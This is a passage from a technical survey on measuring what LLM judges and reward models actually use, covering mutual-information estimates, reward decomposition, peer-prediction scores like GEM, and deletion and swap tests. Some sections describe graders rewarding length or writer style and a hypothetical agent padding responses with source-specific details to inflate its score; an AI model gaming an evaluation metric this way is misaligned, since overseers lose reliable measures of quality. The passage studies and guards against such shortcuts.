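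The subtracted term, $H(S\mid X,Y)$, matters for LLM judges because they often sample their verdicts at random, so the same input can produce different scores. A judge that picks 7 or 8 by coin toss without reading anything has $H(S\mid X) = 1$, but $H(S\mid X,Y)$ is also 1, so the mutual information is 0. An evaluator can estimate $H(S\mid X,Y)$ by grading each response several times. The result separates random noise from dependence on the response, but it doesn't show which part of the response matters.

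Reward models are harder to measure this way because their scores are decimals that almost never repeat. If four responses to a prompt get four different scores, the entropy measured on those four is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, however small the differences are. A model that bases its score on the prompt and adds a millionth of a point for each word in the response would reach the same 2 bits as an excellent grader.

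*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem inside neural networks. In a deterministic network with common smooth activation functions, the mutual information between the input and a layer's output is infinite for continuous inputs. For discrete inputs, it equals the entropy of the input, whatever the network has learned. Earlier researchers got finite, changing values by rounding the outputs into bins, but those values depended on the bin width. On a dataset of 4,096 inputs, the estimates approached 12 bits, or $\log_2 4096$, as the bins got narrower. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of this research, calls such estimation for deterministic networks "problematic, if not futile".

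Goldfeld and colleagues' solution is to add random noise to the network, so that differences much smaller than the noise no longer count. An evaluator could do the same with a reward model's scores. Suppose scores within each prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and the evaluator adds normal noise $N$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$I(S+N;\,Y\mid X) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

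This mutual information is finite, but it depends only on the within-prompt variance and the chosen noise level, so it adds nothing to the variance decomposition.

### A grader with one bit about the response and none about quality

The solution is to measure what a score reveals about quality. Suppose a grader compares two responses to one prompt and always picks the longer. Let $S$ be the position (first or second) of its pick, $Q$ that of the response human raters consider better, and $L$ that of the longer response. The responses are in random order, so $S$, $Q$ and $L$ are each "first" half the time. Human raters prefer the longer response in 75% of pairs.

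The grader's pick has an entropy of 1 bit and follows entirely from the responses, so the grader has 1 bit of information about them. Its information about quality is much lower. Before seeing the pick, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which response is better. After seeing it, the observer knows that the pick is right with probability 0.75:

$$I(S;Q) = 1 - \left(0.75\log_2\frac{1}{0.75} + 0.25\log_2\frac{1}{0.25}\right) \approx 1 - 0.81 = 0.19.$$

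If the observer already knows which response is longer, the pick adds no information, because $S$ and $L$ are always the same. Therefore $I(S;Q\mid L) = 0$.

Three other graders on the same pairs show what each number can detect. One is right 75% of the time regardless of length, one is always right, and one is always wrong.

| Grader | Bits about the responses | Bits about quality | Bits about quality, given length |
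|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the longer response | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Right 75% of the time at any length | 1 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

The first column doesn't distinguish any of these graders. The second column separates good graders from mediocre ones but gives the first two graders the same value, and their accuracy is also the same. Only the third column shows that the first grader provides no information beyond a word count. No column separates the last two graders, because an observer who knows that a grader is always wrong can reverse its picks. Mutual information measures how well scores could predict quality if they were interpreted in the best possible way, so an evaluator has to report accuracy or correlation as well.

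### The quantity to estimate

For a grader in general, the example points to

$$I(S;Q\mid X,F),$$

where $Q$ is a trusted rating and $F$ is a list of surface features such as length and formatting. This is what the score reveals about quality to someone who already knows the prompt and those features. Conditioning on the prompt removes credit for predicting which prompts get good answers. In a pairwise test with random order, the prompt alone gives no clue to the better response, so a prompt-only judge gets zero without any further correction.

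A low value does not prove that a grader is bad. Conditioning on length lowers the perfect grader in the table from 1 bit to 0.81 because length predicts quality. Part of that prediction may be legitimate, as with the medical answer that was longer because it included a warning. Conditioning removes credit for the warning to the extent that length predicts it.

A high value can also mislead. The list $F$ covers only the features the evaluator chose to measure, so a grader that just follows bullet points can still get a high value if bullet points correlate with quality and $F$ leaves them out. Conditioning on $F$ can even give a high value to a grader that does no better than chance. Suppose a grader picks the first response whenever the better one is also the longer one, and otherwise picks the second. Its picks are right half the time, but anyone who knew the lengths could work out the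 better response from every pick, so its value is 0.81. Real graders are unlikely to behave like this, but the possibility is another reason to check accuracy too.

### Information that a real observer can use

Shannon's definitions assume an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encrypted messages to illustrate the problem with this assumption. Intercepted messages contain a great deal of information in Shannon's sense about an enemy's plans, because an unlimited observer could decrypt them, but they contain almost none for anyone else.

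Their alternative, called usable information or V-information, starts from a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer can actually use, such as all linear models or all versions of one neural network. The usable entropy of a target $Q$ given an input $A$ is the lowest average prediction loss within that family, and usable information is the reduction in loss from seeing the input:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Q\mid A) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[A](Q)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Q) = H_{\mathcal V}(Q) - H_{\mathcal V}(Q\mid A).$$

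Here $f[A](Q)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true value of $Q$ after seeing $A$. If the family contains every possible predictor, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues show that if the family contains only linear predictors with normally distributed noise of fixed variance, the formula gives the share of variance explained, $R^2$, multiplied by the variance of the target. The squared correlation that evaluators already report is therefore a kind of usable information for an observer limited to linear predictors.

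In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) applied the conditional version to human preferences. They fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model, to predict which of two responses people preferred. One version was given the full text, one only the difference in word count, and one both. On SHP, a set of 385,000 preferences inferred from Reddit upvotes, the full text gave 0.117 bits and length alone gave 0.066. A rule that is right about 65% of the time, and wrong equally often in both directions, also gives 0.066 bits. The text added 0.069 bits when the model already had the length. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where paid workers compared chatbot replies, length gave 0.037 bits and the text added 0.079.

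On SHP, length alone thus provided more than half as much usable information as the full text. This result describes the ratings, not any grader, but a reward model trained on them could get more than half of the available improvement by counting words. Usable information can also differ from Shannon information. Under Shannon's chain rule, the information in the length plus the information the text adds beyond it should equal the information in the full text, because the text determines the length. Here the sum is 0.135 bits, but the full text provided 0.117. Either the estimates are slightly off, or T5 predicted better when the word counts were written out than when it had to infer them. The second is possible because computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

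An evaluator can apply the same procedure to a grader by training one predictor of human preferences on surface features and another on those features plus the grader's score. The second predictor's improvement over the first on unseen pairs estimates how much information the score adds. A predictor that is too weak will miss information, so a result near zero is weaker evidence than a clearly positive one.

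### Why estimation is hard on text

A pairwise verdict and a human preference have two values each, so an evaluator can estimate their mutual information by counting. Even then, the estimate tends to be too high, because chance patterns in a finite sample add to it. If a score with $a$ values and a rating with $b$ values are unrelated, the estimate from $N$ independent responses is too high by roughly $(a-1)(b-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits. With 20 score values, 5 rating values and 500 responses, the excess is 0.11 bits, more than length contributed on SHP. Evaluators usually correct for this by shuffling the ratings, measuring the information again and subtracting the result from the original estimate.

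Mutual information between whole texts is much harder to estimate, because almost every text in a sample occurs only once. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit for any method that makes no assumptions about the data. If the method produces a lower bound that is correct 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then its bound from $N$ samples will almost never exceed

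$$2\ln N + 5$$

nats, the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits each. With 5,000 samples the ceiling is about 32 bits, and with a million it is about 47. Doubling the sample adds only 2 bits.

The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. A sample of $N$ texts with no repeats could have come from an unlimited supply of texts or from a pool of only a few times $N^2$ texts. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either text, which for the small pool is about $2\ln N$ nats plus a constant. A conservative estimate has to stay within that limit, even when two long texts about the same subject share hundreds of bits.

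Practical methods don't provide the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest writing the mutual information as a difference between two entropies and estimating each from how well a trained model predicts the text. The resulting estimate may be too high or too low, but it can be large. Another approach is to ask a language model for the probabilities directly. *PromptNCE* (2026) tests methods of this kind on three datasets with human-derived reference values. In one method, the model divides probability among listed candidates and an "other" category. Performance depended strongly on the structure of the dataset, so a method that works on one kind of text may not work on another. Developers also use mutual information estimates as training objectives, in information-bottleneck reward models and in the debiasing method of *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic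 Guidance* (2025).

### Splitting a reward into prompt-free and prompt-related parts

A grader can also fail by judging the response without considering the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of Bradley–Terry training. Most response pairs appear in the data with only one prompt, so a model can lower its loss on a pair without using the prompt.

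In their first test, they measured the gap between the scores that QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, gave to the preferred and rejected responses in two of its training datasets. They then replaced each prompt with randomly chosen prompts from the same data. The gaps stayed centred on their original values.

This result can be consistent with the wrong-prompt test above, in which most reward models' scores fell by 3 standard deviations or more. If both responses lose about the same amount when they become irrelevant, the gap between them stays the same. A stable gap is not necessarily a fault, because a random prompt makes both responses useless as answers, and the better-written one may still deserve the higher score. Stronger evidence would come from prompts that should reverse the preference, such as a request for a brief answer in place of a request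 for a detailed one.

Mao and colleagues divide the reward into two parts that add up:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y).$$

The prompt-free part of the reward, $r_2$, depends only on the response, and $r_1$ is the prompt-related remainder. A Bradley–Terry prediction depends only on the difference in reward between two responses, so the analysis uses the gaps $\Delta r$, $\Delta r_1$ and $\Delta r_2$.

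Mao and colleagues define the prompt-free part by averaging preferences, rather than rewards, over many prompts, because a few extreme prompts can dominate an average reward. In their example, one response scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and another scores 0 on those rare prompts and 1 everywhere else. The first has a much higher average reward, although the second is better for 99.9% of prompts.

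For each pair of responses, let $W$ be the preference that the model expresses with the actual prompt, and let $\tilde W$ be a preference drawn at random using the average probability over prompts. Let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the preferences implied by $r_1$ and $r_2$ alone. Mao and colleagues require that

$$I(Z;\tilde W) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\tilde Z;\tilde W) = I(\tilde Z;W).$$

The first condition means that the prompt-related preference reveals nothing about the average preference. The second is meant to keep the prompt-free preference from containing anything specific to the prompt, and they prove that it holds whenever $r_2$ depends only on the response. A constant $Z$ would satisfy the first condition trivially, so they also maximize the entropy of $Z$. They prove that the following solution is optimal:

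$$\mathbb E_{x\mid y_1,y_2}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big] = \tfrac12.$$

$\Delta r_2$ is the amount to subtract from every gap so that, on average over prompts, the model has no preference between the two responses. Other divisions can satisfy the information conditions, because they constrain only averages over the whole dataset. This division has the clearest interpretation, since it removes the average preference from each pair separately.

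Finding $\Delta r_2$ requires no estimate of mutual information. The left-hand side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a binary search works:

1. Start with a range wide enough to contain any possible gap between two rewards.
2. Subtract the midpoint of the range from the gap under each sampled prompt, convert the results to probabilities with $\sigma$, and average them.
3. If the average is above one half, keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise keep the lower half.
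4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.

If the gap is 3 under one prompt and 1 under another, and the prompts have equal weight, the prompt-free gap is 2 and the prompt-related gaps are 1 and −1. If the gap is 1,000 under one prompt and −1 under two others, the prompt-free gap is about 0.1, while a plain average would be 333.

The choice of prompt weights is critical. In principle, a prompt's weight is proportional to how likely it was to produce both responses, which a developer can calculate if they have the model that wrote the responses. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the real prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest equally among the sampled prompts. Suppose the gap is 3 under the real prompt and −3 under all the others. With $p = 0.5$ the prompt-free gap is 0, and with $p = 0.9$ it is about 2.8. The reward model is the same in both cases, so the size of its prompt-free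 part depends partly on the weights the evaluator chooses.

### What the decomposition improved

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to select training data, to avoid strengthening preferences the reward model already has regardless of the prompt. At each step, they update the model on pairs with small or negative gaps and set the others aside to retry later, up to a limited number of times.

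Mao and colleagues first built a dataset in which the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training quickly produced large prompt-free gaps in favour of long responses. Selection kept these gaps smaller and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average on RewardBench from 50.6 to 55.8. For a second dataset, they reversed the preference in some of the pairs and added an instruction to the prompt to be as short or as long as possible, so that the reversed choice was correct. Ordinary training on this data gave 46.4, selection gave 51.6, and ordinary training on the original pairs alone gave 52.0. According to Mao and colleagues, selection prioritized the original pairs, which were harder to learn. The gain from 46.4 to 51.6 therefore came at least partly from training less on the added pairs, and it doesn't show that the model learned to follow both kinds of prompt.

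On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, selection raised the RewardBench average of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B from 0.72 to 0.82. RRM, an existing method that augments the training data, reached 0.77. Mao and colleagues' method also did better when reward models trained on SHP were used to pick the best of 32 responses, with a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 44.7%, compared with 41.1% for RRM and 35.8% for ordinary training.

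These results support using the method to choose training data, but they are weaker evidence that the two parts measure what their names suggest. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may not be sums of the two parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score. In a simulation where the two parts were multiplied instead, the estimated prompt-free gap was still smaller for most pairs in which the shorter response was preferred, so it could still guide selection. Mao and colleagues exclude LLM judges that compare two responses, because the order of the responses affects the verdict.

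Even an accurate decomposition can show only that a preference holds across prompts, not whether it comes from accuracy or from length.

### Mutual information as the score

The methods so far measure a grader, but mutual information can also replace one when several people or models have responded to the same task. If two reviewers read a paper carefully, each review should help predict the other, whereas vague praise helps predict very little.

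Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this idea into GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. Let $c$ be the candidate review under evaluation and $r$ another review of the same paper, which need not be especially good. A language model calculates how probable $r$ is with and without $c$ in its prompt:

$$\mathrm{GEM}(c,r) = \log p(r\mid c) - \log p(r).$$

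If reading the candidate review raises the probability of the other review from $2^{-200}$ to $2^{-170}$, the score is 30 bits. The average score over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two sets of reviews. Before the calculation, GPT-4o rewrites both reviews in a standard style so that shared wording and tone count for less. A variant called GEM-S also includes the paper's abstract in the prompt when computing both probabilities. This estimates the mutual information conditional on the abstract, so a reviewer who merely restates the abstract gains little.

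The main theoretical attraction is resistance to manipulation, which follows from the data-processing inequality. Let $C$ be the candidate's review, $R$ the other review and $C'$ a rewritten version of $C$. If the rewriter has no other access to $R$ or the paper, then

$$I(C';R) \le I(C;R).$$

The proof applies the chain rule in two orders, along the lines of the short argument in *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017):

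$$I(C,C';R) = I(C;R) + I(C';R\mid C) = I(C';R) + I(C;R\mid C').$$

The term $I(C';R\mid C)$ is zero because the rewrite adds no information about $R$. The last term cannot be negative, so $I(C';R)$ cannot exceed $I(C;R)$. Padding, flattery and a more confident tone therefore cannot raise the true mutual information.

The guarantee covers averages over many tasks, not the score of one review. It also assumes that the reviewers do not coordinate. If everyone agreed to insert a code word derived from the paper's title, their reviews would share more information without being any better. Xu and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which all reviewers submit text from GPT-4o and the method may unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

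The inequality also holds for the true mutual information, while GEM uses a language model's estimate of it. Xu and colleagues assume that the language model's probabilities are close to the true ones for every candidate review, which they call a strong assumption. They prove that, under this assumption, a more informative reviewer scores at least as high as a less informative one, up to a small error. An estimate from a limited model is closer to usable information, which processing can increase, so rewriting a review to make it easier for the model to read could raise the review's score.

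Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether GEM resists manipulation in practice. Xu and colleagues altered reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, and compared GEM with a GPT-4o judge. The table gives the average change in score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
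| Deleted sentences filled in by GPT-4o | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replaced by a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Empty sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge responded most strongly to deleted sentences, so it was sensitive to content. But it scored reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract well above reviews by people who had access to the whole paper. GEM and GEM-S gave the abstract-only reviews lower scores, and their scores did not rise significantly after rephrasing or padding.

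The judge still agreed more closely with a human expert, an instructor who had graded about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The rank correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.54 for the judge, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM. Without the rewriting step, GEM's correlation fell to 0.30, which suggests that shared style adds noise to the estimate.

Under GEM and GEM-S, several large language models scored higher than the average human reviewer of the ICLR papers. When Xu and colleagues also conditioned on the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had listed, the human reviewers scored highest. The researchers suggest that the models had been repeating the authors' statements, which human reviewers tend to leave out.

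### Asking whether two responses share a source

GEM requires token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace them with a yes-or-no question. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both appear to come from the same source, such as the same news article. Half the work is with real pairs and half with mismatched ones. The score is

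$$\text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} - 1.$$

A model that recognizes 80% of real pairs and rejects 90% of mismatched ones scores 0.7, while one that always answers "yes" scores 0.

This score is a lower bound on a different kind of mutual information, based on total variation distance:

$$I_{\mathrm{TV}}(C;R) = \tfrac12\sum_{c,r}\big|p(c,r) - p(c)\,p(r)\big|.$$

The sum measures how far the real pairs are from what independent responses would produce. Like Shannon's version, it obeys the data-processing inequality, but it cannot exceed 1. Robertson and Koyejo extend McAllester and Stratos's theorem to a family of such measures. With $N$ samples and a constant $k$ that sets the confidence level, the most that any assumption-free method can reliably certify is about $\ln(2kN^2)$ nats for Shannon's measure and $1 - 1/(2kN^2)$ for total variation. The limit for Shannon's measure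 may be far below the true value, but the limit for total variation is close to the maximum of 1. Using total variation therefore removes one obstacle to certifying high scores, though a particular language model may still be poor at recognizing real pairs.

GPT-4o-mini produced translations, summaries and peer reviews under about 30 instructions in each of ten datasets. Some instructions asked for faithful work, possibly in an unusual style, and others asked for distortion, invention or minimal effort. The same model then answered the same-source question and also served as an ordinary judge of quality. Robertson and Koyejo measured, in standard deviations, the difference between the average scores of good-faith and problematic responses.

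The same-source test separated the two groups by more than half a standard deviation in all ten datasets, with an average gap of 5.3. The judge did so in nine datasets when given the source, with an average gap of 3.5, and in only four without it. On the peer reviews, the judge without the source scored the problematic responses 1.7 standard deviations higher than the others.

Despite these averages, the judge with the source did better than the same-source test on one translation dataset and on summaries of medical papers. When Robertson and Koyejo repeated those two experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, the judge did better again in both, by 4.7 to 1.9 and by 9.7 to 6.7. The same-source test has its clearest advantage when the judge has nothing to check a response against.

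In a harder test on individual items, the evaluators checked how often a pair of faithful responses to a source scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic response. Chance is 50%. The same-source test averaged 73% and the judge with the source averaged 66%, even though the judge's figure pooled its verdicts from many comparisons.

Robertson and Koyejo then altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways: flipping the case of every fifth letter, inserting tags, adding strings of the letter X, and inserting short codes throughout. The item-level figure for the same-source test fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%. The figure for the judge with the source went from 66% to between 54% and 67%, and the judge without it stayed near chance.

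The raw same-source scores rose by 0.03 to 0.11 after all four changes. The inequality does not rule this out. The tags and codes depended on the source, so they gave matching responses something new in common. But flipping letters added no information and still raised the score by 0.07, so the language model's answers can also change when the true mutual information does not. Robertson and Koyejo did not test an agent that fills its response with source-specific details to increase the overlap. They expect this could raise scores while making responses worse for readers.

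Their peer-review results show that higher agreement does not always mean higher quality. Actual ICLR reviews scored 0.82 on the same-source test, while low-effort reviews by GPT-4o-mini and reviews written under instructions to manipulate the paper's results both scored 0.89. The comparison responses came mostly from the same model, so a human reviewer who noticed something different had less in common with them. Robertson and Koyejo say the method measures shared information, not correctness, and advise against using it alone to rank responses.

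*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared GEM, the same-source measure and LLM judges on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The judges correlated best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation. A new method, which estimates mutual information between the separate statements in two texts, was the most robust overall and correlated competitively with human ratings. However, a method passed a manipulation test if its average score did not rise significantly, which is easier for a noisy method than for a precise one.

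One of their tests reverses a review's verdict, from accept to reject or vice versa, while keeping its structure and vocabulary. They expect a good method to lower the score, but the data-processing inequality doesn't imply that it will fall. If a reviewer reversed every verdict, anyone who knew this could reverse them back, so the mutual information with other reviews would stay the same, as it did for the grader that was always wrong. Any drop in the score has to come from the language model assigning a higher probability to two reviews of the same paper agreeing than disagreeing.

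## Removing or swapping the response

An evaluator can remove the response from a grader's input, or swap it for another, and record any change in the score. The idea comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Classifiers given only the hypothesis did surprisingly well, because the hypothesis writers had left clues to the answer in their wording. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares its audit of a preference benchmark to these hypothesis-only baselines.

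### Three tests and their controls

| Test | The grader's input | What to measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The prompt and instructions, with no response | Agreement between these scores and human ratings of the missing responses | The agreement that the prompt alone can produce |
| Fixed reply | Each prompt with the same reply | How much the scores still differ between prompts, and whether they track the grader's normal scores | A second, unrelated fixed reply |
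| Same-prompt swap | Each prompt with another response to it | Whether the score follows the human rating of the new response | The human rating of the response it replaced |

Deleting the response takes the least work because it needs no new material. Replacing it with a fixed reply keeps the input in its usual form. But any fixed reply, such as the promise to help that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used, suits some prompts better than others, so an evaluator should repeat the test with a different reply and trust only the differences between prompts that appear both times. Swapping responses to the same prompt requires at least two rated responses for each prompt.

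### The prompt-only floor

Deletion should not be expected to bring a grader's agreement with human ratings down to zero. Without a response, the grader becomes a prompt-only judge, with a between-prompt share of 100%. The within-prompt term in the identity for the overall correlation disappears, which leaves

$$r = \sqrt{B_O}\; r_b \;\le\; \sqrt{B_O}.$$

The highest correlation with human ratings that a grader can reach without seeing the response depends only on how much those ratings differ between prompts. In HelpSteer, prompts account for 26% of the variance in human ratings, so the limit is 0.51. In Landesberg's benchmark, they account for 81% of the variance in the labels, so the limit is 0.90. In HelpSteer2, they account for almost none, so the limit is about zero, even if the grader's scores come entirely from the prompt. On data like that, the evaluator has to compare the scores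 given without the response with the grader's normal scores instead of the human ratings.

The prompt-only floor is the agreement a predictor achieves from the prompt alone. An evaluator can estimate it by predicting each response's rating from the ratings of other responses to the same prompt. If each prompt has only one rated response, the evaluator can instead train a predictor on the prompts' text. *No Answer Needed* (2025) compares such predictors, which estimate from a question whether a language model will answer it correctly. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) includes an "answerless" setting, in which a language model learns to make the same prediction from the prompt and the name of the answering model. A trained predictor is a stricter control than an ordinary judge with the response removed, because training lets it learn which prompts tend to get good answers.

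### Five music judges without the music

The fullest set of these tests is in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), which tested five open models as judges. It used MusicEval, a set of 2,748 clips from 31 text-to-music systems. Fourteen experts had rated the clips from 1 to 5 for musical quality and for alignment, meaning how well each clip matched its text prompt. Each judge received the prompt and the clip and gave a rating on the same scale.

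The judges' quality scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.11 to 0.31 when the judges had the audio, and at only 0.01 to 0.05 when they didn't. The correlations without audio were all below the prompt-only floor of 0.08, which was estimated from experts' ratings of other systems' clips for the same prompt. The judges' agreement with the experts therefore depended on the audio, but it was weak compared with the agreement among experts, where one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.61.

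The floor was higher for alignment, because some prompts are harder to follow than others. It was 0.19 across all clips, and the judges without audio reached only 0.02 to 0.07. Among clips from a single music system, the floor was 0.28 and the judges with audio reached 0.17 to 0.34. Only the strongest judge, Qwen3-Omni, was above the floor. For the other four, the ratings of other systems' clips for the same prompt predicted the experts' opinion better than the judge's own rating of the clip did. The swap test below confirms that these four judges were using the audio, even though their correlations were below the floor.

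The floor also exposed a weakness in the dataset. Twenty-five of the 31 systems used the same 100 prompts, so a prompt-only judge would give all 25 the same average score. The other six used prompts from their own demonstration pages, so their prompts partly identify the system. A judge that ignored the music could use this to reach a correlation of up to 0.28 when ranking systems.

### Following the clip played or the clip it replaced

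In the same-prompt swap, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced each clip with another system's clip for the same prompt, with a duration within two seconds of the original. They then fitted the regression

$$S = \beta_1 O_{\text{played}} + \beta_2 O_{\text{replaced}} + \text{error},$$

where $S$ is the judge's score and the two $O$ terms are the experts' ratings of the clip played and the clip it replaced. All three variables are standardized, meaning that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

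The earlier example with two prompts shows how to read the coefficients. Suppose the evaluator swaps the long and short responses to each prompt.

| Judge | $\beta_1$, response present | $\beta_2$, response replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Length-only | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Matches the human ratings exactly | 1 | 0 |

A prompt-only judge has equal coefficients because its score has the same relationship to both ratings. The difference between the coefficients is therefore the useful quantity. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the score's correlations with the two ratings, and let $B$ be the correlation between the ratings themselves. The standard formula for a regression with two predictors gives

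$$\beta_1 - \beta_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{1 - B}.$$

If the evaluator picks the two responses at random, the prompt contributes equally to $c_1$ and $c_2$, so subtracting one from the other removes its contribution and leaves the slope of scores on ratings among responses to the same prompt. The swap is therefore closely related to the within-prompt correlation, and it has the same weakness, because the length-only judge passes both tests easily. Matching the clips by duration, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did, removes that shortcut.

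The table gives the results for musical quality.

| Judge | Correlation with audio | Correlation without audio | $\beta_1$, clip played | $\beta_2$, clip replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

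The difference between the coefficients was clearly above zero only for Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni. For alignment, all five judges' scores rose with the rating of the clip played, with coefficients of 0.12 to 0.31, and the rating of the clip it replaced had no positive effect.

The results for Qwen2.5-Omni show why it is worth running both tests. The deletion test suggests that its agreement on quality depended on the audio, but in the swap test its quality score did not follow the rating of the clip it received. This could happen if the judge picked up something that clips for the same prompt share, such as their genre. That would match the results for the text reward models whose scores clustered by prompt even when they no longer received the real prompt.

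A judge can also respond to the clip without grading what the instructions ask for. Qwen3-Omni's quality scores evidently depended a good deal on how well the music matched the prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted those scores from the experts' alignment and quality ratings, alignment had a coefficient of 0.37 and quality only 0.07. These coefficients are imprecise because the experts' two ratings correlate at 0.74 within a system. Pairing clips with the wrong prompt, which left the music unchanged, lowered Qwen3-Omni's quality scores by 1.05 points on the five-point scale. The other four judges' quality scores fell by at most 0.11.

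In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with images. They asked judges which of two to four computer-vision outputs was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness, and counted how often the judges agreed with the claim in the paper that published the images. The best judge agreed 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% expected by chance. When the researchers substituted blank tiles or another question's images, agreement fell to between 26.9% and 33.0% for all six judges tested this way. These judges needed the images but made little use of the criterion, keeping 86% to 97% of their accuracy when the question was changed to "Which output is better overall?"

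### Eighteen features that matched a fine-tuned judge

With a content-blind baseline, the evaluator leaves the grader unchanged and trains a much simpler predictor without access to the content, then compares the predictor's agreement with the grader's.

Yang and colleagues used this method on EmoPrefer, a benchmark for judges of emotion descriptions. Each item has a video of a person and two descriptions of their emotions, and a human annotator has chosen the more accurate one. The video serves as the prompt and the descriptions as the responses. In the second version of the dataset, seven models wrote the descriptions, and every pair compares two different models. After ties were removed, 1,625 pairs remained.

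Their baseline was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability. Four of its 18 features were based on the lengths of the two descriptions, and the other 14 recorded which of the seven models wrote each one. It received neither the text of the descriptions nor the video. The table compares it with judges of about 7 billion parameters, using weighted F1, a score out of 100 that is close to the percentage correct on this task. Guessing scores about 50.

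| Predictor | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Pairs that contradict the writer prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Length and writer | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text, video and audio | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Video judge without fine-tuning | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

On the full set, the baseline was within about one point of both fine-tuned judges. The writer mattered much more than length, since the writer's identity alone gave 65.5. Removing the video and audio made no measurable difference. On pairs of similar length, the text-only judge scored 65.6 and the judge that also had video and audio scored 65.3.

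The judges never received the writers' names, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies identified the writer from the description 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. The writers' win rates with the annotators ranged from 32% to 79%. The writer prior, a rule that always picks the writer with the higher win rate in the training data, agreed with the annotators on 66% of pairs.

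To confirm that the baseline relied on identity, Yang and colleagues shuffled the writers' names, which lowered the names-only version's score to 47.3. Swapping the names in the test data reversed 45% of the full baseline's choices, and swapping the lengths reversed 32%. These tests explain why the baseline succeeded, but they don't show what the judges did, because the researchers did not rewrite descriptions in another model's style and grade them again.

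### Where the label contradicts the prior

The evidence about the judges comes from the 552 pairs in which the annotator preferred the writer with the lower win rate. A judge that compared each description with the video could still be right on these pairs, while one that recognized a favoured style would be wrong. The fine-tuned judges chose the writer with the higher win rate on 63% to 80% of them. The best result on these pairs, 41.5, came from a version that wrote out its reasoning first, but it scored only 59.7 overall.

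A judge can score below 50 here without relying on style, because selecting pairs by their labels also selects annotator mistakes. One annotator provided each label in this version of the dataset. Suppose the writer with the higher win rate has the better description in 80% of pairs, and the annotator is right 75% of the time regardless of which writer is better. The label would then favor the other writer in 35% of pairs, close to the actual 34%. The annotator would be wrong in 57% of those pairs, so a perfect judge would agree with only 43% of their labels. Annotator error could therefore explain a score in the low forties, but under these assumptions it could not explain the text-only judge's 20.4.

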